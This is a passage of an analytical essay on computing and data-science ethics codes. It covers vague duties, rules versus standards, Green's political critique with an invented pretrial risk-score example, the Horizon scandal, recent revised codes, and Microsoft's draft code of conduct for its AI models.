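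A drafter can deal with part of this problem by stating that the analyst owes a duty to the applicants. The clause still would not let them dismiss or sue the analyst, as a patient might a doctor. It also would not help when the affected people have opposing interests, as claimants and taxpayers did over the welfare fraud score. Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police. Licensing would give some duties legal force, but legislators would have to act first.

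### Employers and lawsuits

Employers may be the reason some duties are vaguer than others. Green quotes Stark and Hoffmann's observation that codes assert commitments to the public, but "the morality of a profession's or an employer's motives are not scrutinized". Greene and colleagues found the same gap in the AI statements, where design decisions received much closer scrutiny than business decisions. Washington and Kuo add that some codes seem to be written for consultants who can turn down work, whereas many technologists work for an organisation that has the final say.

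If employers' power causes vagueness, codes should state duties that serve employers more clearly and firmly than duties that might harm their interests. ASIS&T's guidelines fit this prediction. Members must tell their employers about any conflict of interest, without exception, but they should promote equal access to information only "within the scope permitted by their organizations or work". Their duty to report and publish freely is also subject to "the best interests of their employers or clients", so an employer embarrassed by a finding could cite the code to justify suppressing it.

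A more innocent explanation is that the drafters may have wanted to demand only what members could do. A librarian, for example, can't open a private archive to the public without permission. The ACM similarly acknowledged in its 1992 guidance that a professional who objects to an assignment and fails to change it may "be obligated, by contract or by law, to proceed as directed". But the next sentence makes the professional's ethical judgement the final guide on whether to continue, which leaves the employee to deal with the conflict.

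Drafters can remove this kind of vagueness. The software engineers' code, for example, protects employers' secrets only where that is consistent with the public interest. ASIS&T could easily delete its qualifications. An employer could still dismiss someone who relied on the new wording, but that person could at least show that the profession had asked them to act as they did.

Fear of liability is a more speculative explanation for the vagueness. A court may use a professional code to decide what counts as reasonable care, so a precise rule could help an injured person sue a programmer who had broken it. A committee of practitioners therefore has a motive to choose weaker wording, such as "strive" instead of "shall".

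However, definite rules can protect people from lawsuits. A developer who has run every test the code requires can point to the code in court, whereas one who was only told to be careful has to persuade a judge that they were careful enough. Washington and Kuo found that associations, which want to protect their profession's reputation, were more careful than companies to specify who is responsible for harm. Gotterbarn even hoped that courts and legislators would come to treat breaches of the software engineers' code as negligence. The clearest sign of legal caution in the ACM's history is a law firm's warning about defamation claims, but that warning concerned publicity and does not explain the wording of the clauses.

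### New tools and old sentences

The ACM's own history showed that the pace of technology is a reason to leave testing methods out of a code, but not duties of conduct. Likewise, the rule in ASIS&T's guidelines on disposing of users' data has needed no change since 1992, although hardly any of the machines that held the data then are still running.

Medicine also shows that a profession can keep detailed rules current if it keeps revising them. Computing societies have been slower to revise theirs. In 1992 the ACM expected to revise its guidelines more often than its code, which is a sensible way to combine lasting principles with current detail, but it did not adopt a new code for almost 26 years. ASIS&T's board began a review in 2016, when Knox asked members for edits, but the guidelines on its website are still dated May 1992. Frequent revision takes money and volunteers, so the delays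 are a problem of organisation more than of drafting.

The preamble to the 1992 ACM code gives another reason for wording its imperatives generally, unrelated to technology. The drafters wanted to stress that the principles of computer ethics come from broader ethical ones. It is reasonable to remind programmers that computing has no morality of its own, but a code can explain where a rule comes from and still state the rule, as the guidance on privacy did.

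### Agreeing without a shared theory

Vagueness also has defenders. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), argued that people with deep moral disagreements can live under common laws because they don't have to settle everything at once. Judges often agree on who should win a case, and on a modest principle that explains the result, without agreeing on the theory behind it. Such limited agreement saves time, lets people cooperate without giving up their convictions, and leaves room for the law to change.

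Sunstein was mainly defending agreements that specify conduct without settling its moral foundations. A programmer who believes in natural rights and one who cares only about consequences can both accept a rule to delete medical records after five years, even though they may never agree on why privacy matters. Most of the sentences that critics quote, such as promises to serve the public good, record agreement on an ideal but leave the conduct open, so his defense doesn't seem to cover them.

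Sunstein also recognised that people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it covers. People who write constitutions often do this with principles such as free speech, and leave later generations to work out the details. A young profession might reasonably do the same with "fairness", since its members have too little experience to know which definition will cause trouble, and a premature rule could make a mistake hard to correct. Data for Democracy's volunteers nearly made such a mistake when they drafted an instruction for practitioners to remove data on race, which would have made discrimination harder to detect.

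The same defence has a drawback for people outside the profession. While members put off deciding what fairness means, companies continue to release models that score applicants, who are subject to whichever definition the company finds convenient.

### Standards without judges

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when their details are settled. Lawmakers settle the details of a rule in advance, while courts settle those of a standard afterwards. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to follow, and standards adapt better to unusual cases.

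A simplified version of the calculation shows when each makes sense. Let *D* be the extra hours needed to draft a rule, *s* the hours a rule saves each time someone applies it, and *e* the average cost, also in hours, of the cases it handles badly. If people face the decision *n* times, the rule is worth writing when

*n*(*s* − *e*) > *D*.

Suppose a rule on testing lending models takes 1,800 more hours to write than a standard. Each time a team applies it, the rule saves three hours of argument but wastes an average of two because it fits some models badly. It makes up the extra writing time after 1,800 decisions. If the models vary so much that the bad fit wastes three hours or more, it never does. Rules therefore suit common and similar decisions, such as how long to keep customer records. A standard is probably the best anyone can do for a rare decision that varies from case to case,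 such as whether to build a new kind of weapon.

This is the best defence of the ACM's broad principles, but it works only if someone eventually supplies the details. Drivers know roughly what "reasonable speed" means because courts have decided thousands of cases and published their reasons. Hospitals have ethics committees to help interpret broad principles. The ACM has held few proceedings, most of them private, so its members have almost no precedents for interpreting "the public good". They have to work out for themselves what the standard requires, and it becomes no clearer with use.

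A professional society could make its code easier to apply without changing the text. It could publish anonymous summaries of its decisions or ask a panel to answer members' questions in writing. An engineer unsure whether an error rate was acceptable could then look up the panel's answer to a similar question. The answers would not have the force of a court's judgment, but colleagues could rely on them when deciding whether to refuse work.

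### The "ever aware" clause rewritten

Some of the vagueness can go immediately. Here is an invented replacement for ASIS&T's sentence about being ever aware:

> A member who finds that an information system serves one group of users much worse than another shall report this in writing, within thirty days, to someone who can correct it. Members owe this duty to the users, who often cannot see the difference themselves, and an employer's instruction does not override it.

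The clause forbids silence, identifies the people it protects, gives a reason and ranks the duty above the employer's wishes. It mentions no technology. It applies equally to a librarian with a faulty catalogue and an engineer with a biased search engine, so a varied membership need not prevent such a clause. ASIS&T's members are already obliged to disclose the biases they find, so the new clause adds little to what they have accepted in principle.

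"Much worse" is still a standard that a panel would have to clarify through cases. The clause also doesn't say what should happen after the report. Suppose the search engine works well for millions of people but badly for a few thousand who speak a minority language, and fixing it would make it slower for everyone else. The members of ASIS&T would probably disagree about what to do next, and better wording cannot resolve that disagreement.

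## 2018 to 2025: The argument that ethics is necessary but not enough

In *Data Science as Political Action*, Ben Green argues that disagreements such as the one over slowing a search engine for the sake of a few thousand users are political, and that data scientists should treat them that way. He posted the first version in November 2018. A revised version appeared in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue by members of a Harvard working group on ethics and technology.

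Green's position softened between versions. In an abstract from January 2019, Green urged the field to embrace politics "instead of ethics codes". By 2021, Green accepted that ethics helps data scientists reflect on their work, but still described professional ethics as narrow and lacking "normative weight".

### From a starting point to a political aim

The argument has five steps:

1. Ethics codes in computing rarely commit anyone to definite principles or obligations. Green takes this from Stark and Hoffmann's study of codes, along with the idea that ethics should be a starting point.
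2. Data scientists build tools that help decide who gets a job offer, what news people see and where the police patrol. They therefore take part in politics, which the political scientist Harold Lasswell defined as "who gets what, when, how".
3. No neutral answer settles which of these effects are desirable. A data scientist who tries to stay neutral accepts the values that already prevail.
4. A code that takes no position on a tool's purpose can improve how people build the tool, but cannot show whether they ought to build it.
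5. Data scientists who want just outcomes must therefore argue openly for political aims. They must also compare each tool with other reforms, including ones that use no technology.

The first step is too strong, because the ACM's privacy principle forbids things that companies often want to do. But the argument doesn't depend on that step. The invented clause on lending models would prevent the release of an untested model, though it doesn't address whether banks should use scores to decide loans at all.

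The second step is true but proves little by itself, because a supermarket manager who sets the price of bread is also a political actor by Lasswell's definition. Data scientists differ mainly in that their decisions affect more people, few of whom know about those decisions.

Green's third step uses an example from the historian Peter Norton. When cars crowded into American streets in the 1920s, many cities asked traffic engineers for a neutral solution. The engineers assumed that efficient traffic benefited everyone and timed the signals to keep cars moving, which helped to turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. Any other timing would also have favoured somebody, so the engineers could not have been neutral. But the example fits badly with Green's further claim that attempts at neutrality are conservative, in the sense of preserving the status quo, because these engineers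 changed it a great deal. Their mistake was not examining the aim of their work, which happened to favour drivers.

Projects presented as serving "social good" have the same problem, because the phrase covers both a project that scrutinises the police and one that assists them. The first used machine learning to predict which police officers were likely to be involved in incidents such as racial profiling or improper use of force. The second classified crimes in Los Angeles as gang-related, using records from a police department with what Green calls a long history of abusing minorities.

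The fourth step describes existing codes better than codes in general. A professional society could adopt a definite rule, such as one forbidding its members to build facial recognition for the police, but the members would first have to argue about policing. Green also places ethics differently from Stark and Hoffmann, closer to a finishing point than a starting point. In the preprint's conclusion, Green treats ethics as an appropriate framework once people have settled the major questions of structure, policy and values.

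### An accurate and fair score for jailing people before trial

American courts keep many people in jail before trial because they cannot pay bail. Some data scientists, defence organisations and US senators have proposed replacing money bail with a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Green argues that such a score could be accurate and fair by its own measures and still help preserve an unjust practice.

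In an invented county, police arrest 2,400 people a year, 600 from the east side and 1,800 from the west. The two sides have equal populations and equal amounts of crime, but the police patrol the west side much more heavily. On both sides, one defendant in five would miss court if released. The county now jails the 40 per cent of defendants who cannot pay bail, and these defendants are no more likely to miss court than the others.

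The county then adopts a score and jails the fifth of defendants from each side that it marks as high-risk. We assume, generously, that three-quarters of them would have missed court. The score wrongly marks about 6 per cent of the defendants who would have turned up and fails to mark 25 per cent of those who would not. These rates are the same for both sides, so the score passes the usual tests of fairness between groups.

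The county could also release everyone and send reminders. Suppose that these would prevent a quarter of the missed hearings.

| | Jailed before trial | Jailed, but would have come to court | Miss court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash bail** | 960 | 768 | 288 |
| **Risk score** | 480 | 120 | 120 |
| **Release with reminders** | 0 | 0 | 360 |

The score does better than cash bail in every column, so a team that compares it only with the present system will recommend it. Compared with release, using the score means jailing 480 people to prevent 240 missed hearings. The team cannot decide whether that is worth doing from any measure of accuracy or fairness.

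The fairness tests also don't account for what happened before anyone became a defendant. The west and east sides have the same amount of crime, and the score treats defendants from both sides equally. Using the score still sends 360 people from the west side to jail and 120 from the east side, because the police had already treated residents unequally.

Green traces the two reforms to different ideals. People who support the score accept that courts will jail some defendants before trial and want the courts to choose better, while people who support release want to end pretrial jailing. The social philosopher André Gorz called a reform "reformist" if it starts from what an existing system can accommodate, and "non-reformist" if it starts from what people need. In Green's view, data scientists almost always propose reformist reforms.

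Green compares this habit to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the best next step and so may settle on an option that is better than the nearby ones but not the best overall. The comparison explains why cash bail is too low a benchmark. But a greedy algorithm needs a measure of what counts as better, and people who disagree about jailing defendants don't agree on one. And no one can measure how good a society without prisons would be before trying to build it.

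Whether risk scores help preserve detention depends on political behaviour. Green suggests that they make detention look scientific and let officials take credit for reform while ignoring larger changes. Experienced campaigners also came to distrust the scores. In July 2018 more than 100 advocacy groups called for ending money bail without adopting risk scores. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long championed the scores, stopped supporting them. Its reversal suggests that adopting a modest reform doesn't always stop people from demanding a bigger one later.

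The opinion polls that Green cites are less helpful. In one, 71 per cent of voters in New York State supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, which does favour release. In the other, voters nationwide supported ending cash bail by 46 per cent to 24, but that result supports risk scores equally well, because adopting them would also end cash bail.

### Moral philosophy and ethics-washing

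A moral philosopher might ask whether a county may ever jail people for something they have not yet done, while a company that sells risk scores is more likely to ask its ethics team to check the error rates. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green again distinguishes moral philosophy from tech ethics as people practise it, and adds that in the latter "ethics" can mean moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or mere compliance. People who defend moral philosophy may therefore make a company's checklist seem more credible, while critics who leave the word "ethics" to companies give up a method they need for their own criticism.

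Ethics-washing means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism and resist regulation without a commitment to behaving differently. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a case from the European Commission's expert group on AI, where only four of the 52 members were ethicists. His job was to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross. Industry representatives removed them, and he called the resulting guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague".

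In 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the broader accusation that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits, and that companies funded researchers and conferences to spread such talk. Some people in the field replied that Ochigame had ignored everyone who had used ethics to expose harm. Others agreed with the accusation and added that they had never called their own work "ethical AI".

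These accounts are good evidence about motives and about what disappeared from particular documents, but weaker evidence that ethics prevented regulation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 banned some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, even though the expert group's guidelines no longer contained red lines.

A company's later conduct is often easier to judge than its motives. Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put democratic freedoms at risk. It then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. The promise was already fairly definite, so better wording would not have helped much, but nobody outside Microsoft could hold the company to it.

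The charge fits professional societies less neatly, because the ACM has no advertising business to protect. The 1975 Asilomar conference, as Green describes it, is a closer parallel. Biologists there wanted to show that they could govern genetic engineering themselves. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could discuss. A profession can avoid outside control in this way without any company asking it to. But the software engineers' code is some evidence against a wish to escape the law, because its drafters hoped that courts would use it against careless engineers.

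### Words that challenge power

In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein sort the vocabulary of this debate into two columns. The first column lists ethics, bias, fairness, accountability, transparency and understanding algorithms. They say these concepts secure power because they attribute problems to individuals or technical systems. The second column lists justice, oppression, equity, co-liberation, reflexivity and understanding history, culture and context. They say these concepts challenge power because they involve acknowledging that power is distributed unequally and trying to change that.

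Someone looking for bias in the county's risk score will compare its mistakes on the east and west sides and find no difference. This is a reasonable check, but it examines only the software. Someone looking for oppression will look beyond the software and ask, also reasonably, why the police arrest three times as many people on the west side.

However, the columns are a poor guide to how people will use the words. A company can put "equity" in its mission statement as easily as "fairness", and accountability does threaten the powerful when a court can order them to pay. In the same special issue as Green's articles, the philosopher Lily Hu says that some slogans work better than others but that no choice of words guarantees a movement's success. Hu describes the state of tech ethics as a failure of deeds as well as words.

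### Whether social justice is more definite than the public good

Green wants data science to serve social justice, and uses the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's definition of a social justice project as a long-term, organised effort to "eliminate oppression and empower individuals and groups within a just society". Oppression is an unjust situation in which one group systematically denies another access to society's resources over a long period.

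These definitions are more specific than the phrase "the public good". They direct attention to groups, resources and long periods of time, so a project that only makes life more convenient for people who are already doing well would not count. But one definition contains the word "just" and the other "unjust", so readers need some idea of justice before they can apply either, and they are likely to disagree about what justice is.

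Suppose two of the county's data scientists are equally committed to social justice. One wants to build the score because it would keep 480 people out of jail this year, most of them poor and from the west side. The other refuses because it would make jail before trial respectable. Each can quote Collins in support. Green's account of the prison abolition movement doesn't resolve their disagreement either. The movement's members pursue only reforms that reduce or replace the use of prisons and police. The score would reduce the number of people in jail, but members would have to predict whether it would also delay a larger reduction.

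A further difficulty is that the west side residents the data scientists want to help may disagree among themselves about policing. Some have lost relatives to jail and others to violence.

Green accepts much of this. Green calls it "wildly unrealistic" to expect all data scientists to share one political vision, and doesn't require them to have precise answers to every political question. They do have to act on principles they have stated and be prepared to defend them. This improves on "social good" because a colleague can object to an aim once someone has stated it. Still, social justice does not supply the content missing from the codes in a form that a professional society could copy into the next edition. People would have to argue for each rule, as the drafters of a code already do.

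### Who authorised data scientists

Green anticipates the objection that data scientists who merely apply their existing methods to better causes would still be shaping society without deliberation or accountability, which he calls "fundamentally undemocratic". Even with good intentions, a small group of well-paid specialists, whether abolitionists or supporters of the police, has no obvious right to decide how a county treats defendants.

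As a remedy, Green proposes that data scientists design tools with the people those tools affect, and give them a say in whether a tool should exist. Some cities have already set up civic bodies to oversee the use of surveillance technology. Green also mentions people's councils, modelled partly on Athenian democracy, that could hold data scientists to account.

Participation and social justice can conflict. If a west-side council asked for a tool to predict burglaries, a data scientist who considers predictive policing unjust would have to either build it anyway or go against the council's wishes. In the preprint, Green calls for advocacy that respects democratic deliberation, which rules out secretly building something different but doesn't settle whether to build the tool. Councils also have to represent people who cannot attend meetings, including defendants in jail.

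The objection is weaker when we distinguish three things a data scientist might do. A data scientist does not need permission to refuse to build the score, since people may generally decline work they think is wrong. Nor do they need a mandate to argue against the score in public. They would need one to quietly adjust the score so that it marks fewer people, because the county would then be following a policy nobody there had chosen.

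Building the score requires deciding how many people to mark, however, and if the county doesn't specify a number, the team will choose one by default. A professional code could address this fairly easily by requiring the team to show elected officials the three rows of the table in public and record which one they chose. Members who disagree about prisons could all accept this rule, though it would not make the officials' choice just.

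Refusal also has limits as a form of politics. Green mentions two data scientists at AT&T who declined to work on a project for ethical reasons. The company excused them and gave the work to other employees.

### Bietti's defence of moral philosophy

Bietti (2021), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that most corporate ethics is a façade but thinks that some critics are wrong to conclude that moral philosophy is a distraction from law, justice or political action. Bietti calls this dismissal "ethics bashing". Anyone who says that a company's ethics board is a sham, and that this is bad, is making a moral judgement, so the critics are themselves engaged in moral philosophy.

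Bietti's example is surveillance, which people oppose for at least three reasons. It may discourage them from developing their own ideas, because they fear someone will use what they do against them. It may harm them, for instance through discrimination. It may fail to respect them as equals, because it is secret and targets some people more than others. Each reason supports a different policy. Someone worried about harm might accept surveillance with strong safeguards, while someone who objects to the disrespect might want to ban it.

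The same method helps with the risk score. If jail is wrong because of the harm it does, the score is defensible as a step away from cash bail. If it is wrong to jail people for what others like them tend to do, making the score more accurate does not make it more defensible. Supporters and opponents had been arguing with statistics, and this method could at least help them find out what they disagree about.

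Bietti also uses moral philosophy to criticize corporate ethics, arguing that ethics work inside a company usually does society little good because management decides what happens to it. It has little value as inquiry either, because the employer limits the conclusions it may reach. And it can make people think that someone has dealt with a problem. For example, Bietti thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, draws attention away from the algorithms that decide what users see.

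Bietti's defence of moral philosophy is good, but it does little to defend professional codes, and Green can accept nearly all of it. Bietti lists Green's *Data Science as Political Action* among works that separate ethics from politics too sharply. Yet in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green calls moral philosophy essential to improving technology. Much of the dispute is about which activity should be called "ethics".

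Bietti is less persuasive about law. The legal scholar Paul Nemitz had asked which problems of AI can safely be left to ethics and which need enforceable rules. Bietti objects that law and morality are not separate, since judges and officials rely on moral commitments when they interpret the law. That may be so, but Nemitz's question is still sensible, because a defendant can appeal against a judge's interpretation of a statute but not against a software company's interpretation of its values.

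### Two camps and a middle position

Since 2020 the NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, has asked researchers to discuss the social consequences of their work, a requirement that started a bitter argument. In *Atomist or Holist?* (2023), Travis Greene, Amit Dhurandhar and Galit Shmueli explain the argument as a conflict between two ideologies. Atomists believe facts are and should stay separate from values, while holists believe the two are inseparable. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli want each camp to show more empathy for the other, and propose ways to reduce the hostility.

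Green is a holist, and that description helps explain why some data scientists see a call for politics as an attack on science. But the county's table partly supports both views. Once the county has defined a missed hearing, an atomist and a holist can count them and get the same number. To define one, the county must make a value judgement about whether to count someone who arrived an hour late because the bus broke down. Neither the atomist nor the holist can work out from the count how many missed hearings justify a night in jail.

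*In Defense of Sociotechnical Pragmatism* (2023), by David Watson and Jakob Mökander, argues that people should judge each automated system in its context, including who uses it and for what purpose. Watson and Mökander reject both the belief that only better algorithms can cure society's imperfections and opposition to automation on principle.

Green, who asked data scientists to judge algorithms by their real-world effects, could agree with that too. The remaining difference is which alternatives to consider. A pragmatist who compares the score only with cash bail will approve it in one county after another, each time with good reason. After fifty such decisions, jail before trial may be more firmly established, although nobody voted to keep it. Pragmatists can avoid this by including release among the options every time, which is much of what Green recommends, even if they don't call it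 politics.

### Law, pressure and Vardi's change of mind

The other half of the claim, that ethics is necessary, is also open to question. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft soon made similar announcements. Bietti attributes these decisions to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd rather than to the companies' ethics procedures. Green likewise credits the most notable improvements in technology to collective action by activists, workers, journalists and scholars. If collective pressure can make a company change course, the change can happen without its engineers having a code of ethics or acting on conscience.

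The people applying the pressure had moral reasons for it, as did the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, so some moral judgement is necessary in the sense that matters to Bietti. But those reasons can come from religion, experience or party politics as well as from a profession, so a professional code is at most one of several ways to apply that judgement.

*Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (Vardi, 2019) discusses the scandals of 2018, when the Boston Globe declared an ethics crisis in computer science. Writing in Communications of the ACM, Vardi agreed that computing needs ethics, but called the trouble "a public policy crisis". Vardi argued that people who dislike a business model that depends on surveillance should regulate it, and noted that regulation had made cars safer and more fuel-efficient. Another Vardi paper, *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*,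 supplies a reason for looking outside companies in its abstract, which describes corporations as "driven by profits, not ethics".

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that companies can capture law just as they capture ethics, and that injustice often comes from the laws already in force. In Virginia, Amazon increased its political donations tenfold over four years before legislators passed a privacy bill that the company had drafted. When Uber faced several scandals at once in 2017, its board hired a former US attorney general to investigate its workplace culture. The company changed its chief executive and its governance, but kept the pricing practices that squeezed its drivers. Dealing with what was unlawful made the rest of Uber's business look more legitimate.

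These examples weaken the case for relying on law alone, but they don't make law and ethics equivalent. A badly written statute can still give a driver grounds to sue, which a vague code doesn't, and a later legislature can improve the statute.

By 2022 Vardi had become more critical of the industry, writing that the business of surveillance was "perfectly legal, and enormously profitable", but also unethical. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the view that there was only a policy crisis. If a business is legal but unethical, the people who work in it have a moral problem that they cannot leave to legislators.

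In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (2025), Vardi withdrew an earlier dismissal of the ethics crisis. Vardi asks whether Big Tech is supporting the public good and, if it isn't, what its employees should do about it. Vardi can ask this without giving up on regulation, because legislators can change what a company is allowed to do, but engineers have to decide whether to work there in the meantime.

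Green's argument is least useful to that engineer if she works alone, because it depends on coalitions and social movements. The ACM code directs her to support the public good and allows her to refuse an assignment, but it doesn't specify whether she should resign, organise her colleagues, or stay and try to make the product less harmful.

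## 2021 to 2026: Professional registers, revised codes and codes written for AI models

An engineer deciding alone whether to stay at a company she distrusts would be in a stronger position if her profession supported her. From 2021, British societies tried to build such a profession for data scientists. In the same period, several older bodies revised their codes, and AI companies wrote codes of conduct for AI models.

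### A title that data scientists can lose

The British Computer Society (BCS) is the chartered body for computing in the United Kingdom. Its Code of Conduct binds every member, and the society can discipline or expel those who break it. The code's four parts cover the public interest, competence and integrity, duty to the "relevant authority" (usually an employer or client), and duty to the profession.

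Parts of the code are as vague as anything in the ACM's codes. Members must have "due regard" for public health, privacy and security, which someone can claim to have had while releasing a system that leaks data. Clause 3e is firmer. It forbids members to misrepresent or withhold information about how well products and systems perform, so they can't keep quiet about a known fault. But a legal duty of confidentiality overrides this prohibition. The clause gives no reason for the prohibition and doesn't specify who is entitled to the information. Because it appears among the duties to the relevant authority, a reader could easily conclude that only the employer is entitled to it.

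In 2021 the BCS, the Royal Statistical Society and several other bodies formed the Alliance for Data Science Professionals. Its member societies assess candidates against a shared standard, which covers looking after data, defining problems, modelling and evaluating results. Those who pass accept the assessing society's code and appear on a public register. The alliance achieved something that Michael Walker's association had attempted in 2013 with little more than a definition. Clients can now check whether a data scientist has passed an assessment, and data scientists who pass hold a title that they can lose.

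However, data scientists can work without the title. British software engineers could already become chartered in the 1990s, but few did because employers didn't ask for it. Few data scientists will probably join the register unless large buyers of data science, such as banks and government departments, start to require registration.

### What a binding code could have done about Horizon

The Post Office scandal was the BCS's best argument for going further. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause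 such shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

In 2024, after a television drama had made the case famous, the BCS called for everyone in a high-stakes technology role to be a registered professional who answers to independent standards. Its argument differs from the one for the Texas licence, which the ACM had rejected on the grounds that no examination could guarantee safe software. The BCS wanted individuals to be accountable, which doesn't require that guarantee.

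It is less clear that registration would have changed what the engineers did. In 1998, before the national rollout, a group of engineers reviewed the part of Horizon that recorded transactions at the counter and reported that the code was very poor. One of them, David McDonnell, told the public inquiry in 2022 that he had wanted it rewritten and that several developers had not been capable of professional work. Managers kept the code. These engineers had already warned their employer, as most professional codes ask. Registration might have helped earlier, by keeping some of the weaker developers off the project.

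Fujitsu's support staff faced a different choice in later years, because they handled faults that sub-postmasters did not know about. Clause 3e seems to apply to them, but an engineer could have replied that Fujitsu already knew about the faults and that a contract forbade telling anyone else. To rule out that reply, the clause would have needed to name the people who relied on the figures and put their interests ahead of the employer's secrets.

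The most serious failure was in court. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution in cases including the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had known of bugs his statements did not mention, and had therefore breached his duty as an expert witness. Jenkins told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained that duty to him. Because the law already imposed the duty, a professional society's penalties would have added little. But if Jenkins's account is right, training required by a professional register could have taught him what the duty involved.

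The Post Office's solicitors and barristers already had everything the BCS was asking for: licences, years of training in their duties to the court, and livelihoods to lose. The prosecutions went on anyway, and the solicitors' regulator later opened investigations into some of the lawyers. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, so defendants had to find faults in a system they couldn't inspect. Changing that presumption would have protected them even if no engineer had spoken up.

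A binding code might have given one engineer the confidence to tell a defence lawyer what Fujitsu knew, and that could have been enough to change the outcome in a case like Misra's. But the code would probably not have stopped the prosecutions by itself.

### What the revised codes say about society

The American Statistical Association revised its *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* in 2022. They apply to anyone who does statistical work, whatever their job title, and explicitly cover developing and deploying algorithms. Their provisions on society are mild. Practitioners should consider how their work could harm groups, including marginalised ones, and how to reduce that harm. The bank's analyst could consider both and still release the lending model the same day.

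The guidelines are much stricter about honesty. Practitioners may not use statistics to mislead any stakeholder, including people the work affects, regardless of their employer's interests or outside pressure. This rule excludes a real option, ranks honesty above the employer's wishes and identifies who benefits, but gives no reason. Under it, the bank's analyst could not call the model fair to older applicants without checking. According to an appendix, organisations should also protect practitioners who follow the guidelines. This partly answers the complaint that codes address only individuals, but the association has no power over a bank.

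Civil engineers went further on the environment. In April 2026 the Institution of Civil Engineers, a British professional body, published a new Code of Professional Conduct. According to ICE (2026), it requires all members for the first time to give the environment full regard in their decisions, which puts it "on a par with health and safety". Members can no longer ignore emissions, but "regard" rules out very little, and putting the two duties on a par does not settle which should prevail when they conflict. If adding forty tonnes of steel would make a bridge slightly safer, one engineer could cite safety in favour of the steel and another could cite the environment against it. The duty presumably benefits everyone who will live with the environmental damage, so no one in particular can complain of a breach.

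The new code also refers explicitly to bullying and harassment, after a 2024 survey of members on sexual harassment. Lichtenberg would have approved of naming the conduct. New sections explain how to raise concerns about a member. The code also gives specific guidance on keeping one's integrity and accountability when using AI tools. That suits engineers who use AI to check a design, while the statisticians' guidelines are more relevant to people who build the models. Paula McMahon, who chairs the institution's ethics committee, said the real test would be how other members used and interpreted the code.

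Engineering teachers were more concerned with whom their code covers. Earlier codes of the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) assumed that members already had codes from their own disciplines. *Revising the ASEE Code of Ethics* (Bates, Jones, Berne and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who educate engineers also include librarians and humanities scholars. It argues that the code should apply to all of them, members or not, because it represents a community's obligations. The revision process included a conference session in 2024 and a public comment period in 2025.

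They describe these obligations as owed "to society and the learners we serve". The obligation to society is familiar. Learners, however, are identifiable people who can say whether a teacher has let them down, much as a patient can with a doctor, so educators have a better starting point for definite duties than most data scientists do. The phrase alone doesn't forbid anything or settle what to do when a student's interests conflict with the public's, for example when a weak student is about to graduate and design bridges. Extending the code to non-members also doesn't give the professional society a way to discipline them.

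### Data scientists at work, and a letter without a code

Few of these revisions drew on evidence about how data scientists handle ethical problems in their jobs. *Beyond technical fixes* (Weaver, 2026), a University of Glasgow thesis completed in September 2025, examined this through semi-structured interviews with working data scientists. The themes include feeling unprepared for ethical issues, receiving unethical requests from clients, and a lack of diversity in teams. Weaver also asked who looks after ethics, and grouped the answers into the organisation, the individual and a mixture of the two.

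That last theme matters for codes because someone who regards ethics as the employer's business is unlikely to consult even a well-written professional code before refusing a request.

Weaver also argues that personal virtue and professional codes cannot deal with structural harms, so ethics courses should teach data scientists about power and social justice. This is close to Green's call for political action. Interviews can show the pressures data scientists face, but the argument about structural harm needs other evidence, because data scientists may never see how a model affects the people it scores.

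On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the United States government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They acted as employees with a shared worry, and neither their demand nor their authority to make it came from a professional code.

Like the Maven petition, the letter showed each signatory how many colleagues shared the worry. But the signatories asked a government to act and did not promise to refuse any work themselves, so an engineer deciding whether to refuse to work on a dangerous training run can't infer from the letter that colleagues would refuse too. A code could add that promise if enough people accepted it, but a code has to suit everyone in the occupation, whereas the letter's more than a thousand signatories only had to agree about one specific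 problem. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were also calling for slower development, though this doesn't prove that the letter persuaded them.

### Microsoft's draft code for its models

AI companies can also write rules for the AI system that does the work. Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of public consultation. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026) and covers the company's own MAI models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

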